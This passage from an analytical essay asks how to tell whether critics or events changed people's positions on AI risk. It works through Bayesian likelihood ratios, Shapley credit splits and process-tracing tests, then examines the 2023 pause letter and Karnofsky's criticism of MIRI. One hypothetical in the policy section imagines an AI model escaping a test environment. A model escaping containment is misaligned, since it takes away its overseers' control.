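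Criticism can also delay a change. Jonathan Bennett, another philosopher, imagined December rain that keeps a forest from catching fire in January, so it burns in February instead. The rain caused the delay, but Bennett thought common sense would not call it a cause of the fire. Lewis disagreed and counted whatever delays an event as one of its causes. Bennett's wording is more informative for the history of a field. If a hostile and careless attack makes a group defend an old forecast for an extra year before events overturn it, the critic caused the delay. Saying that the critic caused the change would mislead a reader.

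This gets harder as the interval between the criticism and the change grows. Lewis observes that historians rarely know what would have happened over long periods, because the alternatives become too speculative, so they trace chains from one event to the next and credit the event at the start. An observer can do the same with a ten-year-old criticism that led to a workshop, then a paper, then a change in somebody's forecast. But such chains can include causes that worked against the result. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking allowed the walk to continue, yet it seems odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking. Lewis accepts that it did. On his view, a critic whose attack leads a researcher to find a better argument for the old position is likewise one cause of the researcher's new confidence.

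### What an argument does that an event does not

The examples so far treat a critic and an event as interchangeable, like two rocks. In fact they act on beliefs in different ways, which are easiest to see in Bayesian terms. Suppose that a person is comparing two hypotheses. The odds are the probability of one divided by the probability of the other, so a belief of 20% means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. When evidence arrives, the person multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other:

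new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

An event supplies evidence, and the person then multiplies. A criticism can do several things that this formula takes for granted.

Criticism may expose an invalid step in an argument. A researcher who believes a conclusion because it seems to follow from some premises should become less confident in it on learning that it does not follow. The only thing that has changed is what the researcher knows about the argument.

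Criticism may also introduce a hypothesis that nobody had considered. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) gives the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She thinks each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen follows the safety rules and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which looks like overwhelming evidence that the kitchen breaks the rules if those are the only two hypotheses. Then it occurs to her that the test strips might be contaminated, which would make every test positive whatever was in the food. The probability of five positives is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003, if the kitchen breaks the rules, and 1 if the strips are contaminated, so the results are 3,125 times more probable under the second hypothesis. Even if contaminated strips had seemed a hundred times less likely than a rule-breaking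 kitchen at the start, they would now be about 31 times more likely.

The inspector thought of this herself, but a critic could have suggested it. Wenmackers and Romeijn represent such a suggestion by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", to the list. Someone who thinks of a new theory splits it off from the catch-all and leaves the relative odds of the old hypotheses alone. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that this scheme loses a standard guarantee that a Bayesian will eventually converge on the true hypothesis, and offers a repair. Even so, a person can calculate perfectly and still be badly wrong because the right answer is not on their list, and more evidence of the same kind won't add it.

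Finally, a criticism may change how strongly an event counts as evidence, by changing how probable a researcher thinks the event was under each hypothesis. If the researcher expects impressive language models whether takeoff is sudden or gradual, seeing one barely changes their odds between the two. If a critic then convinces them that a long series of half-competent models would be unlikely under sudden takeoff, every such model from then on will shift their odds further toward gradual takeoff.

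### The problem of old evidence

Often the event came first, and the critic then reinterprets something everyone already knew. Bayesian theory has trouble describing this. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, pointed out that scientists regularly support new theories with old facts. Einstein argued for general relativity in 1915 partly on the grounds that it explained an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. Other physicists found this very persuasive. But in Bayesian terms, the probability of a theory T given evidence e is

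P(T given e) = P(T) × P(e given T) / P(e)

If everyone already knows e, then P(e) is 1, and so is P(e given T). The right-hand side becomes P(T), so the evidence has no effect.

One response is to ask how much the fact would have raised confidence if people had not already known it. Glymour doubted that this question has a definite answer. For a coin toss, one can use the probability from just before the toss, but the Mercury anomaly had no such moment because confidence in it grew over decades. Le Verrier calculated it in the middle of the nineteenth century, Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890, and Doolittle confirmed Newcomb's result by a different method in 1912. Many AI developments are similar. ChatGPT has a release date, but the evidence that models improve fairly steadily as developers make them larger built up over many results, and researchers became convinced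 at different times.

Three years later, Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, separated two problems. One is why we still call an old fact good evidence for a theory long after we have taken it into account. Garber thought that some version of the would-have-raised answer could deal with this. The other is how an old fact could raise Einstein's confidence in 1915, when he had known it for years. Garber's answer is that Einstein became more confident because he discovered that his theory implied the fact, not because of the fact itself. Standard Bayesian theory cannot represent this discovery, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of every theory. Garber thought this assumption absurd. He wrote that not knowing the smallest prime number above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many books the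 Library of Congress holds.

Philosophers still disagree about how to express this mathematically. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that two later attempts, which extend Garber's approach to theories that make a fact likely without strictly implying it, are either unsound or poorly motivated. However they resolve this, if a researcher has known a fact for three years and changes position this year because of it, the fact alone cannot explain the timing. Something else must have changed, and a new argument about what the fact means is an obvious candidate. The argument need not have come from a critic, though. Einstein did his own derivation, and a researcher can reinterpret an old result without help.

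Garber also notes an exception for theories designed to fit a known fact. Discovering that such a theory fits adds nothing, because its designer already knew it would. This should make people cautious about clever reinterpretations. A critic who worked out a theory of gradual takeoff for other reasons, and then noticed that it fit GPT-3, can cite GPT-3 as a success for the theory, but a critic who devised it to accommodate GPT-3 cannot.

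### A joint cause in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a researcher gives gradual takeoff a probability of 20% and sudden takeoff, the only alternative, 80%. These numbers do not describe the real dispute over takeoff. A critic argues that general ability comes from many small improvements rather than one great insight. The event is a series of language models that improve steadily.

By itself, the argument is mildly persuasive. The researcher thinks critics would be 1.5 times as likely to find an argument this good if takeoff will be gradual as if it will be sudden, so its likelihood ratio is 1.5. A researcher who has not heard the argument would give the event, steady improvement, a 60% chance if takeoff will be gradual and a 30% chance if it will be sudden, a ratio of 2. The argument explains why gradual takeoff would look like steady improvement at an early stage, which changes those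 figures to 80% and 15%. The event's ratio is then 5.33, and the argument and the event together have a ratio of 1.5 × 5.33 = 8.

| What the researcher encounters | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Argument only | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Event only | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Both | 8 | 2 | 67% |

If the argument had not changed how the researcher interpreted the event, the combined ratio would have been 1.5 × 2 = 3, and the researcher would have ended at 43%. The remaining 24 points arose only because the argument made the event stronger evidence. If the researcher announces a change of position on passing 50%, the argument and the event are joint causes of the announcement, because neither would have produced it alone.

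The but-for test now gives too much credit. Without the critic, the researcher would have ended at 33% instead of 67%, so the critic's share is 33 points. Without the event, the researcher would have ended at 27%, which makes the event's share 39 points. The shares add up to 73 points, but the belief rose by only 47 (all calculated from unrounded probabilities). Both shares include the 24 points that needed both causes, among others. A historian of the critics and a historian of the models could therefore each report their own share accurately, but together they would describe more change than took place.

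Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, discusses the same difficulty in dividing credit among charities and donors. But-for shares can exceed the total, as here, and they can also fall to zero. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus without needing the other, so on the but-for test neither contributed anything. Sempere recommends the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each cause the average of what it adds:

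| Order | Added by the critic | Added by the event |
|---|---|---|
| Critic first | 7.3 points | 39.4 points |
| Event first | 33.3 points | 13.3 points |
| Average | 20.3 points | 26.4 points |

The critic gets about 20 points and the event about 26, which add up to the full rise of 47.

This result depends on the properties that Sempere lists as forcing the Shapley formula: the shares add up to the total, causes that contribute equally get equal credit, a cause that never makes a difference gets none, and the order of events does not matter. Sempere expected the last to be the most controversial. If the critic wrote in 2018 and the models came in 2020, anyone tracking the researcher's belief would have seen it rise by 7 points after the essay and by 39 after the models, and would probably have credited the models with nearly everything. The Shapley split corrects for this by also counting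 the opposite order, in which the models come first and add only 13 points. But it gives that order, which never occurred, the same weight as the one that did.

The split also depends on how the observer counts causes. In Sempere's example of a vaccination programme, a charity's share of the credit shrinks when one government is split into ten separate agencies. Similarly, suppose the argument came from two critics who each supplied half, and neither half is worth anything without the other. With three causes instead of two, the critics get about 12 points each, or 25 together, and the event gets 22. Criticism now gets more credit than the event, even though the argument, the event and the researcher's beliefs are the same as before.

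An observer also usually can't measure all four probabilities. If the critic wrote first, a record of the researcher's views might contain the 20%, the 27% and the 67%. It can't contain the 33%, because the researcher had already heard the argument when the event happened. The observer has to guess what the researcher would have thought without the argument, or estimate it from a similar researcher who never read the critic. Half of the critic's credit depends directly on that figure. If the event alone would have taken the researcher to 50%, the critic's share would fall from 20 points to 12.

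So a Shapley split is a reasonable convention for sharing credit once somebody has settled on a list of causes and estimated their effects, but it can't be used to estimate those effects. Saying only that neither cause would have taken the researcher past 50% alone is less precise but requires fewer guesses. If the event has already happened and a critic is deciding whether to write, the relevant figure is the 33 points that the argument would add now, rather than its share of the credit.

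### Why an old argument can succeed after a shock

Political scientists have studied joint causes of this kind for decades, because governments often adopt a proposal years after someone first made it, following a crisis that its proponents did not cause. Their theories deal more with policies than with private beliefs, so they are most useful for explaining changes in companies, governments and other organisations.

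Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) describes how people who want to influence a policy form coalitions around shared beliefs. These beliefs have three layers: a deep core of basic values, a policy core of convictions about the subject, and secondary beliefs about details. In AI policy, the policy core might include the conviction that companies need binding limits on training, and a secondary belief might be about how much computing power should trigger those limits. The framework predicts that people will give up secondary beliefs before they admit any weakness in the policy core. An observer should therefore expect critics to win many small concessions without shifting the main position.

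In the original version, a significant shock from outside was necessary but not sufficient for a change in the core of a policy, because a coalition also had to exploit it. Later versions added shocks from inside the policy area, learning and negotiated agreement as other routes to change. In those versions, at least one route is necessary, but none is sufficient. Shocks from inside, such as OpenAI's July 2026 breach, tend to lead to more blame.

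On this account, a shock can change policy without persuading anyone, by giving one coalition the money, public support or legal authority to do what it already wanted. Learning is a separate route to change. The framework predicts that opponents will learn from each other mostly when conflict is moderate, the data are good, and they meet in a prestigious forum that runs on professional norms. Coalitions ignore each other when conflict is low and defend their positions when it is high. People in bitter disputes also tend to exaggerate how powerful and malicious their opponents are. The evidence is mixed. A 2009 review that Weible and Nohrstedt cite found that learning within a coalition reinforced its existing beliefs, but found no clear pattern for learning between coalitions.

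John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* gives more attention to timing. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's three separate streams of activity, concerned with problems, policies and politics. Occasionally a policy window opens, a brief opportunity to join the three and get an issue onto the agenda. Attention can move to a new problem very fast, but solutions take a long time to prepare. In a passage quoted in the course notes *Garbage Can*, Kingdon describes how specialists try out ideas on each other over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in draft bills, often for years, a process he called "softening up". When a window opens, people use the solutions that are already prepared. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close before anyone uses them.

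Kingdon's account helps explain how criticism that seems to have failed can matter later. Suppose a critic spends five years arguing that AI companies should let outsiders inspect their safety controls, and no company agrees. Then a model escapes from a test environment, and within a month three companies adopt the critic's proposal almost word for word. The escape explains why they acted that month, but not why they chose outside inspection over, say, a larger internal security team. Using Schaffer's four-part comparison, an observer can say that the escape, rather than an uneventful month, caused the companies to act rather than wait. The observer can also say that the critic's work, rather than five years of silence, caused them to choose inspection rather than something else. Each claim would need its own evidence, which might come from process tracing, a method for testing rival explanations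 of a single case.

We should not rely too heavily on these theories. Dowding, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, argues that the framework is largely descriptive, that most of its hypotheses are fairly trivial, and that few of them have much empirical support. The framework is still widely used, and Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025), in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, collect eleven recent case studies. The claim that shocks need somebody to exploit them is also hard to refute, because after almost any policy change an observer can find a group that wanted it. A stricter test would compare similar shocks and check whether policy changed more often when critics had already worked out a proposal.

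## Which evidence can separate the two, and how much do dates show?

Process tracing tests explanations of a single case against evidence from within that case. Political scientists use it to study revolutions, wars and reforms, because they cannot collect hundreds of similar cases and compare averages. Changes of position on AI risk present the same difficulty, since each happened once and nobody can rerun it without the critic.

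### The four tests

In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera set out four kinds of test based on two properties of evidence. TASO's *Process Tracing*, a British guide for evaluators, defines evidence as certain if an explanation could not be true without it, and unique if no other explanation would produce it. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse vanishes and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow to the head.

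- A straw-in-the-wind test uses evidence that is neither certain nor unique. The dog at the stable did nothing in the night, which suggests that someone it knew, such as Straker, took the horse. Passing such a test makes an explanation slightly more plausible, and failing makes it slightly less so.
- A hoop test uses evidence that is certain but not unique. Fitzroy Simpson could have killed Straker only if he had a weapon. He had one, so he remains a suspect, but so does anyone else who was armed. Failing a hoop test eliminates an explanation, while passing only keeps it in contention.
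- A smoking-gun test uses evidence that is unique but not certain. Someone drugged the stable boy with opium in his curried mutton, and the maid had brought the mutton from Straker's household, so the plot began there. Passing confirms an explanation. Failing does it little harm, because most plotters leave no such clue.
- A doubly decisive test uses evidence that is both certain and unique. Passing confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, and failing eliminates it. Single tests of this kind are rare in social science, but several weaker tests can have the same effect in combination.

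The same clue can serve as a different test depending on what the investigator assumes. Simpson was timid. If a timid man could never strike such a savage blow, Simpson fails a hoop test and is innocent. If a timid man would merely be unlikely to strike it, Collier notes, Simpson's timidity is only a straw-in-the-wind test.

Likelihood ratios make these assumptions explicit, and they also allow for the fact that no evidence about a human decision is perfectly certain or unique. Suppose an observer wants to know whether criticism caused a change. Let p be the probability of finding a piece of evidence if it did, and q the probability of finding it if it did not. Finding the evidence multiplies the odds by p/q. Looking for it properly and not finding it multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − q). With invented figures, an observer who starts at 50% would end up here:

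| Test | p | q | Ratio if found | Probability if found | Ratio if not found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 60% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 66% | 0.10 | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 94% | 0.71 | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 98% | 0.05 | 5% |

Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, shows that the value of passing a hoop test or failing a smoking-gun test depends on how common the evidence is, though textbooks tend to treat both results as nearly worthless. He uses the claim that women have high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If the claim is true, women there should do well on literacy and life expectancy. Few places as poor as Kerala do well on both, so passing this hoop test is real support. In the table, lowering q for the hoop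 test from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the ratio for passing from 1.9 to 9.5. If true explanations left a smoking gun 80% of the time rather than 30%, failing to find one would cut the odds to about a fifth of their earlier value.

Weak evidence can also accumulate. Five pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each multiply the odds by 7.6, which raises an observer's confidence in one explanation from 50% to 88%. This works only if the pieces are independent. If five bloggers repeat the same story about why a researcher changed their mind, their posts count as one piece of evidence.

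### Explanations that can both be true

The table treats criticism as either the cause or not, but ruling out criticism does not show that the event was the cause. Zaks (2017) argues in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* that mutually exclusive explanations are exceedingly rare in social science, although the standard advice on process tracing covers only those. Zaks reexamined a well-known study of the Fashoda Crisis, an 1898 confrontation between Britain and France, and showed that the same evidence could support new and sometimes contradictory conclusions once the rival explanations no longer had to exclude each other.

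A critic and an event can each move a researcher part of the way to a new position, or they can be joint causes. One can also have its effect through the other. People may return to an essay they had ignored after a model surprises them, or a critic may design a benchmark whose results later contradict forecasts. In all these cases, strong evidence that the critic mattered is not evidence that the event didn't.

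An observer can word the hypotheses so that only one of them can be true: only the criticism contributed, only the event did, both did, or neither did. Suppose the observer gives each a 25% probability at first, then finds that the changelog of a revised forecast names the critic and that parts of the forecast nobody had criticised also changed.

| Hypothesis | Chance that the changelog names the critic | Chance that uncriticised parts moved | Probability after both findings |
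|---|---|---|---|
| Only criticism contributed | 50% | 10% | 11% |
| Only the event contributed | 5% | 70% | 8% |
| Both contributed | 50% | 70% | 77% |
| Neither contributed | 5% | 40% | 4% |

The changelog by itself would leave "only criticism" and "both" tied at 45%, because it is equally likely under each. An observer who stopped there could easily report that the critic had caused the change and forget the event. The second finding separates the two. (The calculation assumes that, under each hypothesis, one finding does not make the other more likely.)

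### What each explanation predicts

TASO advises evaluators to write down what each explanation predicts before they collect evidence, and to be equally tough on all of them. Otherwise an observer who already has a favourite will test it first and bring in the rival only to explain what is left over. For a change in a position on AI risk, the main predictions are these:

| Evidence | If criticism caused the change | If an event caused the change |
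|---|---|---|
| Content of the revision | It corrects what the critic attacked, by roughly the amount that the critic's point implies | It follows what the event revealed, whether or not a critic had raised it |
| Drafts, changelogs and notes | The critic's name or argument appears where the position changes | The event appears there, and the critic appears later or never |
| People who met the criticism but not the event | They moved too | They did not move |
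| Parts of the position that the event bears on and the critic left alone | They did not move | They moved too |

The content of the revision is often the most useful evidence. Records can show that a criticism arrived and that a position later changed, but not that the criticism caused the change. Wang (2026) partly solves this problem in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* by observing that different causes tend to give an outcome different features. For example, if the Great Recession helped populist parties in Europe, they should have gained most in the regions it hit hardest and among people who had lost jobs or savings.

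This approach suits forecasts because they contain numbers. In the earlier example, a forecaster predicts human-level AI by 2029, using a model that counts one speed-up twice. Suppose the model gives 2031 without the duplicate. If the forecaster removes the duplicate and publishes 2031, that is nearly conclusive evidence that the critic influenced the change. If the new date is 2034 and the duplicate is still there, something else moved the forecast. If the date is 2034 and the duplicate is gone, the critic's point accounts for about two of the five years. A critic who had written only that the forecast was too early could not claim a match, because any later date would fit.

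The details of a policy can also count against the reason given for it. Jacobs (2011), in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, uses the example of President George W. Bush's 2001 tax cuts, which the government sold partly as a stimulus for a slowing economy. Most of the cuts took effect much later and went to the wealthy, who were the least likely to spend the money, so a belief in stimulus explains the design poorly. An observer could examine a company's promises in the same way. If a company says its critics persuaded it to accept outside inspection, but lets inspectors see only what it already publishes, its policy lacks the features that persuasion would have produced.

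Jacobs prefers private drafts and notes to public ones because people have less reason to posture among colleagues who share their goals. Omissions from these records can also be evidence. When German officials designed the first public pension scheme in the 1880s, they discussed it in private as a kind of insurance. The records do not show them considering whether a later government might raid the fund, although officials in other countries worried about that. Jacobs takes this silence as evidence that the insurance comparison shaped what they noticed. If a research group's notes discuss a new language model at length but never mention a critic whom everyone else in the field was discussing, that omission is evidence against the critic's influence. But people can also be strategic in private, and someone decides which records to keep and release.

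The prediction about people who encountered only the criticism is harder to use. Wang discusses a proposal by another philosopher, Runhardt, to compare the case with similar ones in which the supposed cause was missing. He objects that social events are so complicated that the comparison cases nearly always differ in some other way that matters. AI safety has a further problem, because everyone in the field hears about a major model within days. Few researchers encountered a critic's argument but missed ChatGPT, so an observer mostly has to look for people who encountered the argument before ChatGPT came out.

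An observer can more easily find people who experienced the event but not the criticism, and check that a critic's argument reached the person who changed position. Jacobs cites Judith Goldstein's history of American trade policy. By the end of the nineteenth century, economists at US universities largely supported free trade, but Congress ignored them because economists and officials had little contact. Policy changed only after economics had become a normal part of a college education. Evidence of contact is still only a hoop test, because contact is necessary for influence but does not prove it. Alastair Iain Johnston found that many Chinese officials had spent time at Western security institutes before China became more cooperative on arms control, so they could have learned new views there. But the agreements China signed mostly required few sacrifices from its armed forces, and he concluded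 from this that exposure to new ideas could not explain the change.

### Why citations and thanks are weak evidence

A citation doesn't prove that a critic changed the writer's mind, because people cite and thank critics for many other reasons. An acknowledgements section often lists everyone who commented on a draft, including people whose advice the writer rejected. A researcher may change position because of a new model, then cite a critic who had already expressed the new view well. Naming critics also makes a writer look open-minded, and crediting outside experts makes a company look responsible. Jacobs warns of the same problem in politics, where leaders who act for selfish reasons have an incentive to adopt a respectable argument afterwards.

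Suppose that researchers cite a prominent critic 70% of the time when the critic changed their minds, and 50% of the time when something else did. A citation is then 1.4 times as likely if the critic changed their minds, which makes it only weak evidence that the critic did. A more specific acknowledgement, such as "We removed this term because X showed that it counts the same effect twice", is stronger evidence because researchers rarely write one unless X's argument had something to do with the removal.

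With the same figures, a missing citation multiplies the odds by 0.6. In much of AI safety the effect should be even smaller, because people hear arguments in conversation, chat groups and blog comments, and seldom cite any of these. Mahoney's point about easy smoking-gun tests applies here. A missing name is informative if a forecasting team credits whoever finds each error in its model, but it means almost nothing in a speech or a company policy. TASO borrows an example from Bennett and another political scientist, Jeffrey Checkel, in which a person feels in a pocket and finds no coins. This is good evidence that there are none, because the search would have found them, but few searches for intellectual influence are that thorough.

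Evaluators have tried to measure this kind of influence. The French government launched eighty evaluations of its policies between 2012 and 2017. According to TASO, Delahais and Lacouette-Fougère later chose eight of the best, interviewed 5 to 13 people about each, and devised ten tests of whether the evaluation had changed the policy. They judged whether a contribution was possible, then whether it was probable, and then how strong it was. This last step kept them from overstating contributions that were real but marginal. Many of the critics whom researchers thank may have made contributions like these.

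### What dates can show

A cause has to come before its effect, so dates provide hoop tests, which a proposed cause must pass to remain plausible. A researcher who changed position in 2019 did not do so because of ChatGPT, released in 2022, or because of an essay that first appeared in 2021. Passing the test is only weak evidence for a cause, since any change of position comes after thousands of essays, models and conversations.

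Dates can rule out an event or argument as the cause of a change in position only if the observer knows when the person learned of it. Insiders learn of events before the public does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, and outside testers used it in the meantime. If an OpenAI researcher became more worried in January 2023, GPT-4 could be the reason. If someone without access became more worried then, the explanation would have to be something else, such as rumours or ChatGPT.

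People also act on what they expect. Jacobs's research on the British pension scheme of 1925 shows how to check for this. Ministers first proposed to build up a large fund in advance, which would have cost voters more in the short run. A committee of civil servants rejected the idea because it thought politicians would spend the money, and the option then disappears from the records. Since ministers had made the proposal themselves, this suggests that their fear of voters did not end it. For the same reason, the civil servants are unlikely to have rejected it because they expected ministers to do so. An observer of an AI company can likewise look for the moment when the company stopped considering the old policy as an option. Criticism that arrived later did not cause the decision, unless the decision-makers expected it.

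Arguments also spread through conversations, talks and drafts before anyone publishes them. The publication date shows when the public could read the argument, but the critic's colleagues may have heard it a year earlier. If they changed their positions before the essay came out, its argument could still have been the cause.

A long delay between a criticism and a change has at least three possible explanations. People may have ignored the critic and changed their position later because of events, in which case the new position should contain nothing that only the critic had supplied. The critic may have persuaded them slowly, which should leave traces such as partial concessions, seminars on the argument or successive drafts that give it more weight. Or they may have ignored the argument until an event made it look right. Interest in the critic should then jump after the event, and the revised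 position should use the critic's reasoning.

Jacobs takes an example of revival from Peter Hall's study of British economic policy. Officials held on to Keynesian ideas through most of the 1970s, even though the policies were working badly. They abandoned those ideas when high inflation and high unemployment persisted together, which Keynesian theory could not explain. By then monetarism, the main rival theory, was well established among American economists, and British think tanks and journalists had taken it up, so a replacement was ready.

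A person's response to earlier events of the same kind is also evidence. Goldstein found that after the Second World War, US leaders continued to cut tariffs even as the country's trade position worsened and industries lobbied for protection. That is what one would expect if belief in free trade, rather than economic conditions, drove the policy. Similarly, suppose a researcher saw GPT-2, GPT-3 and several larger models without changing position, then changed it a month after reading a critic. If another model was released that month, it is a less convincing explanation than it would be for someone who had moved a little after each release. The last model may still have crossed some threshold that mattered to the researcher.

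Wang collects examples in which the pace or timing of a change points to its cause. New institutions that appear very quickly are probably the work of a small elite, because consulting the public takes time. Bennett used timing to study why the Soviet Union did not use force in Eastern Europe in 1989. Soviet policy shifted when one would expect if its leaders were learning from their failed war in Afghanistan, and this timing favoured that explanation over explanations based on the balance of power or domestic politics.

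### Crowded windows

Dates are least helpful when several possible causes fall between two observations of a person's position. If a researcher states a probability one June and a different one the next, anything that happened in between could be the cause. More frequent observations leave fewer possible causes, but criticism and events tend to come together. Jacobs explains why with the example of Soviet foreign policy under Mikhail Gorbachev. Economic weakness and a Western arms build-up gave Soviet leaders practical reasons to seek better relations with the United States. The same pressures made new ideas about security more credible and helped people who held them gain power. In AI safety, an impressive model gives people a reason to change their views and, at the same time, gives critics a reason to write and a larger audience.

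Comparing groups that encountered the criticism at different times can help separate the effect of criticism from the effect of events. In this invented example, group A reads an essay in favour of slowing AI development in January, group B reads it in June, and both see a powerful new model in March. The figures are the share of each group that supports a slowdown.

| | December | February | April | July |
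|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (reads the essay in January) | 20% | 33% | 53% | 54% |
| Group B (reads the essay in June) | 20% | 22% | 40% | 53% |

By February, group A has risen 13 points and group B 2, so the essay seems to have added about 11. Between April and July, group B rises 13 points and group A 1, which puts the essay's effect at about 12. The model adds 20 points in one group and 18 in the other. The essay therefore seems to work about as well after the model as before it, and hardly changes how people respond to the model. If the essay and the model were joint causes, group A would have moved much further than group B in April.

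Real groups of readers are rarely so easy to compare. People who read an essay in the week it appears are probably more interested in its subject than people who read it five months later, and may have been about to change their minds anyway. Early readers also talk to people who have not read it yet, which makes the groups more alike and the essay look less effective than it was.

### The calls to slow AI down in 2022 and 2023

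Before 2023, people in AI safety mostly tried to make AI safe while others built it, and few argued in public for slowing it down. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thought that this was a mistake. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, argued that trying to prevent anyone from building dangerous machines was an obvious option, "worthy of at least consideration". Three months later, more than a thousand people signed a public call for a pause. The main dates are:

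- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 22 December 2022: Grace publishes her essay, 22 days after ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, 82 days after the essay.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, publishes an open letter. It calls on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

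From this order, ChatGPT seems to have led to the essay, and the essay and GPT-4 to the letter. The first link fails a hoop test, at least for the argument itself, because the case for slowing down was already in circulation before ChatGPT came out. The blogger Scott Alexander had published *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* in August 2022, and Grace discussed it in an interview with Michael Trazzi before ChatGPT's release. By the time her essay appeared, she had been arguing about the subject with people for many months. One reader of the essay recalled telling Eliezer Yudkowsky in July 2021 that it would be good to make work on AI capabilities seem embarrassing. ChatGPT may still have affected when Grace finished the essay and how many people read it.

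The letter's content points to GPT-4. The institute used GPT-4 as the threshold for the pause and cited OpenAI's technical report on the model, so it must have finished the text after GPT-4 came out. It also complained of an "out-of-control race" between AI companies in recent months. OpenAI had written in February that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the institute replied in the letter that this point had come. No essay from December could have supplied these details. But they show what shaped the final wording, not when the institute decided to call for a pause. Eight days is a short time to write such a letter and collect over a thousand signatures, so the institute may have started earlier, in response to ChatGPT, rumours about GPT-4 or people who already wanted a slowdown. Dated drafts would help establish when it started.

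The signatories' stated reasons also favour events as the explanation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the most prominent signatories, wrote in April 2023 that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that AI's unexpected acceleration had changed his mind. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked early signatories why they had signed. Many were worried about how fast companies were competing to release AI systems, and few expected a six-month pause to happen. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but these accounts agree with the content of the letter. Signing did not always reflect a change of mind, since the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, had been warning about advanced AI for years.

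The evidence that Grace influenced the letter is much weaker. In the letter, the institute noted that society had paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning, and Grace had also appealed to cases of restraint. But that comparison was common, and the institute could easily have thought of it without her. The letter's notes do not cite her essay, but they mostly list academic papers, books and company reports, so they might well omit it even if the institute's staff had read it closely. *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview recorded after the letter, includes a question about the letter. Any interviewer would have connected the two, so the question does not show that one influenced the other.

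Grace may have had a larger effect on AI safety researchers, who were more likely to have read her. The obvious period to examine is the 82 days between her essay and GPT-4's release. If researchers who read the essay became more favourable to a slowdown in those weeks, but similar researchers who hadn't read it did not, GPT-4's release could not be the reason. ChatGPT could still have contributed, since everyone knew about it by then and some people were still working out what it meant.

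The months before 30 November 2022 would provide a cleaner test, because Grace was already making her case in person and nobody outside OpenAI's circle had used ChatGPT. Her impression was that people had moved towards her views as she argued with them, but an advocate is not the best judge of that. Other striking systems that had already appeared in 2022 could also have influenced them, including Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, both from April. To measure the effect of her arguments, an observer would need to know what those people thought before and after talking to her, and how the views of others who had seen the same systems but not talked to her compared.

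## Can people say why they changed their minds?

An observer can also ask people why they changed position. Many people in AI safety have explained why in essays and interviews, as Yoshua Bengio did after signing the 2023 letter. Their explanations are good evidence only if they know what changed their minds and remember what they believed before.

The most detailed explanation of a change of mind comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of it. In 2012 he published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By early 2015 he had accepted that the danger it warned about was real. He recorded his views several times along the way, so an observer can compare his explanation with what he wrote at the time.

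### Karnofsky's criticism

Karnofsky had never dismissed the subject. In a June 2010 post on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell 2010), he described "enormous risks and upsides" from AI and called it a shame that many people laughed at the topic. But he did not think donors should support the Institute. He debated his doubts at length with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the Institute's supporters (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011).

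The Institute wanted to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, meaning a very powerful one whose goals fit human values. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, raised three main objections:

- **Friendly AI would still be extremely dangerous.** Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes.
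- **Advanced AI could be a tool instead of an agent.** Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Programmers can usually separate these steps, so Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default and thought that this would be much safer. The Institute had published almost nothing about the idea.
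- **The Institute's scenario depended on too many assumptions,** including a sudden jump to general intelligence. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

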